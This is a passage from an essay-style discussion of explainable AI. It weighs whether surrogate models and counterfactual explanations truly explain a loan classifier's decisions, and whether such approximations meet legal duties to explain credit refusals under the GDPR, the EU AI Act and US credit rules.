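Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates to the simplified models that scientists use, such as Newton's laws of motion. These laws fail at very small and very large scales. GPS satellites, for example, need corrections from general relativity. Engineers can safely use Newton's laws as long as they know these limits and don't mistake the laws for a complete account of motion.

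Mittelstadt and colleagues describe such limits with three terms from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A positive analogy is a property that the model is known to share with its target, a negative analogy is one known to differ, and a neutral analogy is one not yet known to do either. The two-question loan tree and the classifier both require enough income and enough savings, which is a positive analogy. The tree's sharp corner is a negative analogy, because the classifier's boundary is rounded there. If a bank fitted the tree only to applicants earning up to 60,000, the tree's decisions about people who earn 200,000 would be a neutral analogy until someone checked them against the classifier's.

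A person who relies on a surrogate needs to know which of its properties belong in which group. Mittelstadt and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers mostly avoided finding this out. That is less true now that Burger and others have measured where surrogates fail, but a rejected applicant who is given a surrogate is still unlikely to receive this information with it.

For experts, a surrogate can be more useful than an explanation of a single decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues call it a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. A loan officer can use the tree to work out what would happen if an applicant saved another 1,000, or to search for a change that would lead to approval. But an applicant who only wants to know why the bank said no has to work out the answer from the tree.

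### How people explain things to each other

The other half of Mittelstadt and colleagues' argument concerns everyday explanations. They rely on Tim Miller's review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, which found that such explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, so which answer is useful depends on the comparison they have in mind. If the applicant with an income of 50,000 and savings of 500 asks why the bank rejected them but approved a colleague on the same salary, the answer is that the colleague has more savings. If they ask why this bank rejected them when another approved them, the answer may be that the other bank ignores savings.

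People also mention only one or two causes out of many, and they leave out what the listener already knows. LIME also limits the number of words with a non-zero weight, but it selects them by the size of their weights, and the largest weight may belong to something the applicant already knew about. Finally, people explain things in conversation, where the listener can ask follow-up questions, which a letter with a list of weights doesn't allow.

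Some surrogates come closer to this description than Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest. Applicant A's Shapley values are the answer to a contrastive question, namely why A's score differs from that of someone with an income of 10,000 and no savings. But a programmer chose that comparison, and A may not know about it.

It also doesn't follow that an explanation has to have all three properties. Miller's evidence is about what people expect of explanations in everyday life, and Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that scientific models can be partial explanations. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, defend pluralism, the view that different kinds of explanation suit different purposes. For example, one can explain a rainbow by deriving it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere, or by following sunlight as it enters the raindrops and bends. Schuster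 and Boge think methods that don't represent a network's causal structure can still give functional explanations, which describe what a system does but not its mechanism. If they are right, Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection is strong for applicants, who need an answer to one question, but much weaker for developers.

### Counterfactual explanations

The alternative that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose is the counterfactual explanation, a similar case that the classifier would have decided differently. LORE reads such cases off a tree, but a program can also search for them by querying the classifier directly. David Martens and Foster Provost did this for text in 2013, looking for the words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a website as pornographic. For numerical features, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell expressed the search as

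argmin over c, max over λ, of  λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

x is the actual case, c is the counterfactual, T is the score c should get, and d measures the distance between x and c. Since λ can be as large as necessary, any c whose score differs from T gets an unlimited penalty. The solution is therefore the case closest to x among those that score exactly T.

With T = 0.5, the closest counterfactual for the applicant with 50,000 in income and 500 in savings has the same income but savings just above 2,000. With savings of 2,001, the score is 0.5008 and the classifier approves the loan. Following the loan tree and saving exactly 2,000 would have led to another rejection. The search for a counterfactual uses no surrogate, so a surrogate's errors can't affect it.

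Which counterfactual is closest depends on how we measure distance. Suppose someone earns 20,000 and has 500 in savings. If d adds up the changes and treats 10,000 of income as equivalent to 1,000 of savings, the closest counterfactual is an income of about 32,200 and savings of about 2,220. If d weights income and savings equally, the closest is an income of about 30,250 and savings of about 2,750. Both answers are correct for the classifier, but the formula can't determine which would be easier for this person to reach. Páez argues that there is no principled way to choose the measure in any given case.

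Mittelstadt and colleagues are more concerned that a counterfactual may be irrelevant to what the person wanted to know, since it describes only a single point. An applicant who learns that savings of 2,001 would have been enough still doesn't know whether the bank treats women differently from men. A good surrogate could help answer that question, so Mittelstadt and colleagues want researchers to develop both counterfactuals and surrogates.

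A counterfactual may also not work as advice, because changing one feature in real life can change others. If the applicant borrowed money to reach 2,001 in savings, a classifier that also considered debt might reject them for the debt. Karimi and colleagues identified this problem in 2020, and Páez cites it as a reason people need to understand more than the nearest counterfactual.

### Rudin's objection

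Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further than Mittelstadt and colleagues and argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". A surrogate that matched the classifier perfectly could replace it, so nobody would need the classifier. Any other surrogate is wrong about some cases. If it agrees with the classifier 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Someone who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust them and so, Rudin concludes, can't trust the classifier either.

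Rudin adds that even a surrogate that agrees with the classifier on nearly every prediction may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. The model included race, and ProPublica claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may use only features such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

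Rudin recommends using a model that people can read in the first place. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms contain at least one mistake. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS does. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped Rudin's team find errors in the data, which led to significant improvements.

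*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the policy she proposed, under which nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Such a proof would rarely be possible, so the policy would come close to banning black boxes for such decisions.

Rudin's strongest argument is for using readable models, and it doesn't depend on whether surrogates give false explanations. A bank that can get the same accuracy from three rules has little reason to use a neural network and then approximate it. But her evidence comes mainly from tabular data with meaningful features, and it is less clear that readable models can match large networks on photographs or free text. Where they can't, it matters whether a surrogate's imperfections make its explanations false.

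### Whether imperfect fidelity makes an explanation false

The two-question loan tree disagrees with the classifier only about some of the applicants the tree approves. When the tree rejects someone for having less than 2,000 in savings, that reason is also exactly true of the classifier. So an imperfect surrogate can give a true explanation of a rejection.

A surrogate with high fidelity can also give false explanations. The surrogate that used only home ownership matched the classifier on all of the bank's records, but its explanations were all false, because the classifier used only savings. Rudin's example of COMPAS and race has the same structure. Fidelity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a true explanation, because it is an average over many cases, while an explanation is a particular claim that can be true or false regardless of that average.

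Rudin is right that an applicant can't tell which tenth of the explanations are wrong, but the bank often can. It can query the classifier once to check whether the surrogate agrees with it about this applicant, and a few more times to test whether extra savings would have helped. The bank could then withhold explanations that fail. Rudin is wrong, however, to infer from a bad surrogate that the classifier is untrustworthy, because a tree with four leaves would imitate even an excellent photograph classifier very badly.

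An explanation should at least provide some information beyond the decision. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* notes that much of the literature assumes this, usually without discussing it. The loan tree meets this standard despite its errors. The weight of 0.25 for savings at both invented banks doesn't meet it for an applicant wondering whether to save more, because saving more would help at one bank and hurt at the other.

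*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate for answering a chosen set of questions about cause and effect, and measures its error on those questions. The loan tree has low error on "would a higher income have helped?" and high error on "what would my score have been?" The paper also warns that incompatible explanations will do equally well when the chosen questions can't distinguish between them. This happens with savings and home ownership if the bank asks only about people already in its records.

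### Fleisher's defence: surrogates as idealisations

The philosopher Will Fleisher gave a more general reply to Rudin in 2022. Science uses many deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations, that help people understand things. For example, the ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature by assuming that the particles don't interact. Real particles do interact, but the interactions hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature, and leaving them out makes that clear.

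Sullivan (2024) writes in *SIDEs* that Fleisher thinks LIME and similar methods work in the same way. They simplify the classifier, mark which features make a difference to the decision, and focus on one pattern of cause and effect among many. A linear model that gives a word zero weight misrepresents a spam filter whose network processes every word. But if the word made no noticeable difference to the decision, the reader learns something true and useful from the zero. On this view, people can gain real understanding from a surrogate even though it calculates its output differently from the classifier and sometimes gets a different result.

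This seems a good answer to the claim that explanations must be wrong. But surrogates are often not examined as carefully as the gas law. Physicists know when the gas law fails, and they can add correction terms to see how little each one matters. LIME fits a new model for every decision, and usually nobody examines that model in this way. Sullivan also notes that idealisations in science usually leave out the details of particular cases to describe something general, whereas local surrogates distort the general behaviour of a classifier to describe one case.

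### Sullivan's test for deceptive explanations

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone isn't the problem, but asks how to tell a helpful idealisation from a harmful one. Her example of a harmful one is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The assumption, which was later dropped, put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms.

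In her framework, researchers first state what the surrogate is for, such as understanding a decision or finding out how to reverse it. They then choose and justify a type of idealisation, turn its ideals into rules that an experiment can test, and check whether the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits. That last check matters more here than in physics, because people who use the gas law generally know where it is false.

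Sullivan mostly considers minimalist idealisation, which is allowed to distort only what makes no difference to the result. She suggests three possible rules for testing it. The table applies them to the two-question loan tree.

| Rule | What it requires | Result for the loan tree |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The surrogate and the classifier give the same output for every input | Fails at the rounded corner |
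| Elimination | Removing any features the surrogate treats as irrelevant leaves the classifier's decision unchanged | Holds for the applicant with 50,000 in income and 500 in savings, whom the classifier rejects at any income |
| Probability | Another rule holds with a probability above a chosen threshold | Map holds for about 99.4% of evenly spread applicants |

The elimination rule detects errors that fidelity misses. The home-ownership surrogate satisfies the map rule on every recorded applicant, but it omits savings, even though removing an applicant's savings changes the classifier's decision. Sullivan suspects that a surrogate may have to satisfy both rules. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination, although Han and colleagues came close by altering the least important features in their life-expectancy test.

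However, any surrogate that gives every feature some weight passes automatically, because it treats no feature as irrelevant. Default LIME would pass for the applicant with 500 in savings, even though it misleadingly gives their income a weight of about +0.3. A second test would have to check that each feature the surrogate uses affects the decision. The rule's result also depends on the baseline, since applicant A would still get the loan with 3,000 in savings but not with none.

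Sullivan thinks LIME and SHAP mostly fail as minimalist idealisations. She cites a comparison in which the best method approached only 85% agreement with the classifier, and an experiment in which researchers hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. Counterfactuals come directly from the classifier, but they can fail too, because someone has to choose which ones to show.

Sullivan suggests that combining several imperfect methods might succeed where each one fails. Chemists use two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. A developer could similarly combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, but would need a rule for weighing them when they conflict. Sullivan doubts that this would help ordinary users, who could easily be overwhelmed.

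### Páez's defence: surrogates as tools

Páez defends only surrogates that approximate the whole classifier and are simple enough for non-experts to understand, such as small decision trees. He compares them to the toy models scientists use to get a basic grasp of something complicated, but denies that they belong to either of the two main types of idealisation.

Galilean idealisations are simplifications that scientists intend to remove once they have better mathematics or faster computers. Nobody plans to remove the simplifications in a surrogate, because adding back all the detail would only reproduce the classifier. Aristotelian idealisations, which include the minimalist type, keep only the true causes that make a difference. Páez argues that surrogates can't be idealisations of this type either, because many different surrogates can be equally accurate and we have no known truth to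 help us choose between them.

The second argument is weaker than the first. Two decision trees that approximate a loan classifier can test different features first and so give different reasons for rejecting someone with too little income and too little savings, but both reasons are true of the classifier. So even when a classifier has several good surrogates, some of them may identify real causes. Anyone who can query the classifier can also check the surrogates against it.

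Páez's positive proposal doesn't depend on that argument. He thinks a surrogate is valuable if it helps a particular person use the classifier, predict what it would do in other circumstances, and connect its features to things they recognise in the world. A surrogate therefore has to match the classifier reasonably well, and researchers have to test whether its intended users understand it. Researchers often skip that test. Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

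His examples are less convincing. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only age and past failures to appear in court, and does as well as random forests with 64 features. Another is a short list of rules for predicting strokes. Both were fitted to records of what happened to people, not to another classifier's outputs, so they are readable models of the kind Rudin recommends. Only his third example, the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a diabetes classifier, is a surrogate.

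### Where the three defences conflict

Fleisher, Sullivan and Páez all think a surrogate can be partly false and still have value, but they would judge the same surrogate differently. Fleisher presents LIME as a method that can provide understanding. Páez thinks that local methods can't do this by themselves, because people can't generalise from separate decisions without some idea of how the whole classifier behaves. Sullivan objects that LIME has not been shown to distort only what is irrelevant. She also points out that Fleisher discusses what such methods aim for without testing whether a particular one achieves it.

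Suppose a tree agrees with a diabetes classifier 80% of the time, and patients who study the tree become much better at predicting how the classifier would rate them. Páez would consider this good evidence that they understand the classifier. Sullivan would want to know whether the tree had found the features that make a difference, and she thinks 80% agreement may be too low to show that.

Using both tests makes more sense than choosing between them, because they find different faults. People could use the home-ownership surrogate to predict every decision in the bank's records, and only Sullivan's elimination rule would reveal its fault. Conversely, the 50-leaf tree matches the bank's classifier, which adds income and savings, 99% of the time, but a study with users might well show that hardly anyone notices the addition from reading the tree.

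Whether to call a surrogate an idealisation seems less important. Páez considers only two types of idealisation. He rejects the second mainly because there are many equally good surrogates, but that is no objection to Sullivan's proposal to use several models together.

### Understanding how the whole system works

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook object to choosing a separate method for each situation. They accept that LIME and counterfactuals can answer narrow questions, but argue that no collection of such answers shows how a system works as a whole. They say people need to understand the whole system to predict how it will behave in new situations and to use it safely. They extend the objection to methods that describe a whole model, so it also applies to Páez's global trees.

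Their main example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show what CLIP had relied on, but not why. Researchers found the reason by looking inside the network, where some neurons respond to both images and written words.

Kästner and Crook therefore recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, by working out what the parts do and how they interact. In one image classifier, researchers traced how neurons in five early layers combine simple lines into curves. To test their account, they built a small network with connections set by hand to follow the same plan, and it responded to images much as the original did. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) develops this approach with examples from image recognition and language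 models, and argues that it can uncover elements that the usual methods miss.

A defender of surrogates could reply that many people don't need to know how the parts work. An applicant, for example, would learn less from a correct description of the small ReLU network's steps than from the two questions in the loan tree. Highlighting the label on the apple would be enough to alert a developer, who could then test other labels.

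A defender could add that mechanistic accounts are simplified and incomplete too. The description of the curve detector condenses about 50,000 parameters into a few sentences, and it covers one ability of the early layers, not how the network classifies a photograph. Kästner and Crook accept that mechanistic research takes a lot of resources, that it doesn't have to explain every parameter, and that the two approaches complement each other.

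But the defender has no good answer about unfamiliar inputs. A surrogate fitted to photographs without written labels in them wouldn't show what CLIP does with a labelled apple, even if it matched CLIP closely on those photographs. Knowledge of a system's parts, unlike a surrogate, can help predict what the system will do in situations that nobody sampled.

### Explaining the classifier or the world

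Even a complete account of a classifier would not explain the thing it makes predictions about. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine scientists who train an accurate model, explain it faithfully, and then draw conclusions about nature. An accurate model's predictions match what happens, and a faithful explanation matches the model. But even perfect accuracy and faithfulness would not show that the model arrives at its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes. Oh and Jin apply the same reasoning to mechanistic accounts.

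The tree extracted from the diabetes classifier, for instance, correctly showed that the classifier gave a low risk to some older patients with a fungal nail infection. Concluding that the infection prevents diabetes would be absurd, and a physician, not the tree, provided the more plausible explanation. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, as long as other evidence supports taking those hypotheses seriously.

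Páez's suggestion that patients could use the tree to decide how to change their habits has the same problem. The tree can show that lower cholesterol would change the classifier's rating, but medical research is needed to find out whether lowering cholesterol would reduce the patient's risk. Páez acknowledges that surrogates don't provide this causal knowledge.

### Explanations that deceive

People can also mislead others with true explanations. Mittelstadt and colleagues warned that whoever gives an explanation can choose one that discourages the recipient from contesting the decision. A bank that wanted applicant A to believe that savings hardly matter could choose a baseline of 3,000 in savings without any error in the calculation.

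*Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) examines the danger that people will exploit research on which explanations satisfy users. The three properties of everyday explanations show how this could happen. Being selective makes an explanation easier to follow but also gives the explainer a reason to leave out something embarrassing. A contrast can answer the applicant's question or steer them away from it.

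Counterfactuals are open to the same abuse, although each one is exactly true of the classifier. Sullivan points out that advice on how to reverse a decision is limited to things a person can change. If race was the main reason for a rejection, an applicant who receives only this advice won't find out. She thinks such advice can be legitimate as long as nobody presents it as the reason for the decision.

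Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes intentional deception, through fabrication, concealment or manipulation, from unintentional deception caused by a method's flaws or human error. Between them is a grey area where people know about a method's limitations and ignore or exploit them. A bank would be in this grey area if it knew that default LIME could give income a weight even where small changes in income did not affect the classifier's output, but kept sending out the results because customers found them plausible. An auditor would find it hard to distinguish this bank from one that had chosen LIME in good faith.

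## Can an approximation satisfy a legal duty to explain?

In the European Union and the United States, people who are refused credit often have a legal right to an explanation. These laws don't mention surrogates, so whether a bank can use one to explain a refusal depends on how courts and regulators interpret general words such as "meaningful" and "accurately".

### The refused phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025).

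An Austrian phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). D&B told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and refused to tell her more, citing trade secrets. But the information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, so that information couldn't explain the refusal.

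An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that D&B had explained too little. D&B added nothing, and the Vienna city council, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided D&B had already done enough. CK went to court again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought D&B should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted D&B to list scores from the six months before and after hers.

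The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard, because most people couldn't use either to understand the decision. CK has to be able to tell which of her data D&B used, however complicated the calculation was. The Court's main reason was that the GDPR also gives people the right to contest automated decisions, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for them.

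The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, which is the kind of information counterfactual explanations provide. If the actual assessment had produced a different result from equal weighting, D&B had to explain how it arrived at the actual result.

If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. A bank that sends applicants a surrogate model therefore can't rely on trade secrecy to prevent a court from comparing the surrogate with the classifier.

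### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. Its current *Article 86*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must affect them significantly, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the systems listed in Annex III. The law firm COBALT notes that these include systems for assessing creditworthiness.

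Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer refused the loan based on a classifier's score. But it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, this may limit its practical impact.

It is less clear when banks have to comply. An EU law called the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amended timetable, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but postpones three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since 2 August 2026.

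However, a bank could argue that it doesn't owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so arguably no Annex III system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The amending law (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect. Apart from its bans on certain AI practices, the Act applies to operators of these systems only if the design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this exempts a private bank's existing loan classifier from Article 86.

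An applicant could reply that lawmakers left Article 86 off their list of postponed provisions. They justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national assessment bodies weren't ready, and a bank needs neither to explain a refusal to one person. But the bank's argument about the exemption seems hard to dismiss because the exemption is worded so broadly. The dispute matters little for fully automated refusals, since the GDPR applies to them anyway.

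### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons in writing or explain how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, doesn't allow the lender to say only that the applicant's score was too low or that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the lender's reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and include every factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was one, the lender has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

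The rules require very little in other ways. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant hasn't lived at their address long enough. The rules don't fix the number of reasons a lender must give, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

In May 2022 the CFPB's Circular 2022-03 (Federal Register, 2022) took the position that these duties bar lenders from using a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. According to a footnote, after-the-fact explanation methods, which include surrogates, only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation. The footnote adds that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

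The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. It explained in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it now wants to issue guidance only when doing so is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting back its own enforcement. It may reissue some of the documents. The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the CFPB didn't question the content of any of them.

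The circular was never binding, so its withdrawal had a limited effect. The Act and Regulation B remain in force, and in August 2026 the official interpretation still required accurate reasons. The CFPB no longer explicitly tells lenders to validate approximations, but a lender that gives a false reason because its surrogate was wrong can still break the rules.

### What the rules require

Some of these requirements concern what the classifier actually did, and others concern whether a person can understand the explanation.

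| Law | What the classifier actually did | Whether people can understand it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which personal data the company used | Concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful |
| US credit rules | The factors actually scored, with no principal reason left out | Specific, preferably no more than four reasons |

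Surrogates are designed to be easy to understand, so they have a good chance of meeting the requirements in the last column. A printout of a neural network's parameters would be perfectly accurate but would not meet those requirements. The requirements in the middle column are harder for a surrogate to meet.

High average fidelity isn't enough to meet them, because the bank owes an explanation to each applicant separately.

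The requirement to describe the factors actually scored also affects the choice of explanation method. If a US bank's classifier used only savings, the bank couldn't give home ownership as a reason for denying credit, even if a surrogate based on home ownership matched every past decision. Shapley values with conditional replacement can assign importance to a feature the classifier ignores, so marginal replacement is safer for denial letters.

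### Four refused applicants

The loan classifier refuses all four applicants in the next table. The tree is the two-question one that starts with income, and the linear model is the one fitted to all applicants. The linear model's reasons are the features that lower an applicant's score compared with the average applicant, who has an income of 30,000 and savings of 2,000.

| Income | Savings | Reason from the tree | Reason from the linear model |
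|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500 | Savings | Savings |
| 20,000 | 500 | Income | Income and savings |
| 60,000 | 1,500 | Savings | None (it approves the loan) |
| 31,500 | 2,150 | None (it approves the loan) | None (both features raise the score) |

For the first applicant, both surrogates lead to the right reason under the US rules. The tree's path also mentions income, but the bank can drop that condition because it makes no difference. If the bank had recorded 5,000 in savings as 500 by mistake, the word "savings" might be enough for the applicant to catch the error. Helping applicants catch such errors is one purpose of the US notice.

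In the EU, the bank would probably have to say more, and the linear model would then be misleading. The linear model approves anyone with savings of 500 who earns more than about 72,000, but the classifier would refuse this applicant at any income. The tree correctly shows that higher savings would help, although its cut-off of 2,000 is slightly too low.

The second applicant needs both more income and more savings. The tree's path stops at income, so a letter based on it would probably leave out a principal reason. The linear model does better here because it always uses both features.

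The third applicant is in a similar position to CK. The linear model gives a score of 0.53, an approval, while the classifier gives 0.12, a refusal. Describing how the linear model weighs income and savings would explain a decision the bank didn't make, and the Court of Justice's answer to D&B suggests that this wouldn't be enough.

Neither surrogate gives a usable reason for the fourth applicant, who is at the rounded corner of the boundary. The bank could query the classifier and find that an income of about 33,100 or savings of about 2,310 would have been enough.

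The bank could test a surrogate's reasons on the classifier before sending each letter. The CFPB's doubt about whether lenders can validate approximations seems too pessimistic for a classifier with two features. The doubt is more reasonable for a classifier with hundreds of correlated features, where changing one at a time can produce combinations of values that no real applicant could have.

### Where the law is unsettled

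The Court of Justice didn't discuss surrogates, so whether a surrogate can describe the principles "actually applied" is still an open question. A bank could argue that every concise explanation simplifies. The Court rejected a full account of the calculation and cited official guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to convey the criteria behind a decision. By that standard, "we require an income of about 30,000 and savings of about 2,000" is a good explanation of the loan classifier, even though the bank got it from a decision tree.

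An applicant could object that the tree is a different model from the one that refused the loan, and that the word "actually" would mean nothing if any plausible substitute were acceptable. The objection is strong if the bank sends out the tree's reasons untested. It is much weaker if the bank has confirmed on the classifier that those reasons hold for this applicant, because they are then true of the actual decision.

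Courts may also have to decide whether a single counterfactual is enough. The Court's remark about changes in the data supports accepting one, but the Court also wants people to understand which of their data the company used. If the bank told the first applicant only that savings of 2,001 would have led to approval, the applicant wouldn't learn that the classifier also uses income, so a careful bank would mention income too.

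In the United States, the main uncertainty is how a lender may choose the reasons. The CFPB's interpretation accepts two methods for credit scoring systems, and any other method with substantially similar results. Both methods look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants who just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Suppose a bank adds up points for income and savings:

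| | Income points | Savings points |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 10 |
| Average of those who just passed | 35 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 25 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in income when compared with applicants who barely passed, but in savings when compared with all applicants; each shortfall is 15 points. The rules allow both baselines, and the choice between them can change how the reasons rank, so a disagreement between two explanation methods doesn't show that either one is unlawful.

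Lenders can use this to defend linear surrogates. For a system that adds up points, a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the applicant's points for that feature minus the average, so it gives the same result as the second method. However, the loan classifier multiplies its terms and has no separate points for income and savings, so it is unclear what a method's results would have to be similar to. A lender could argue that Shapley values are the natural extension of the accepted methods. A refused applicant could reply that the reasons must be accurate whichever method the lender uses, and that the lender can check their accuracy by querying its own classifier.
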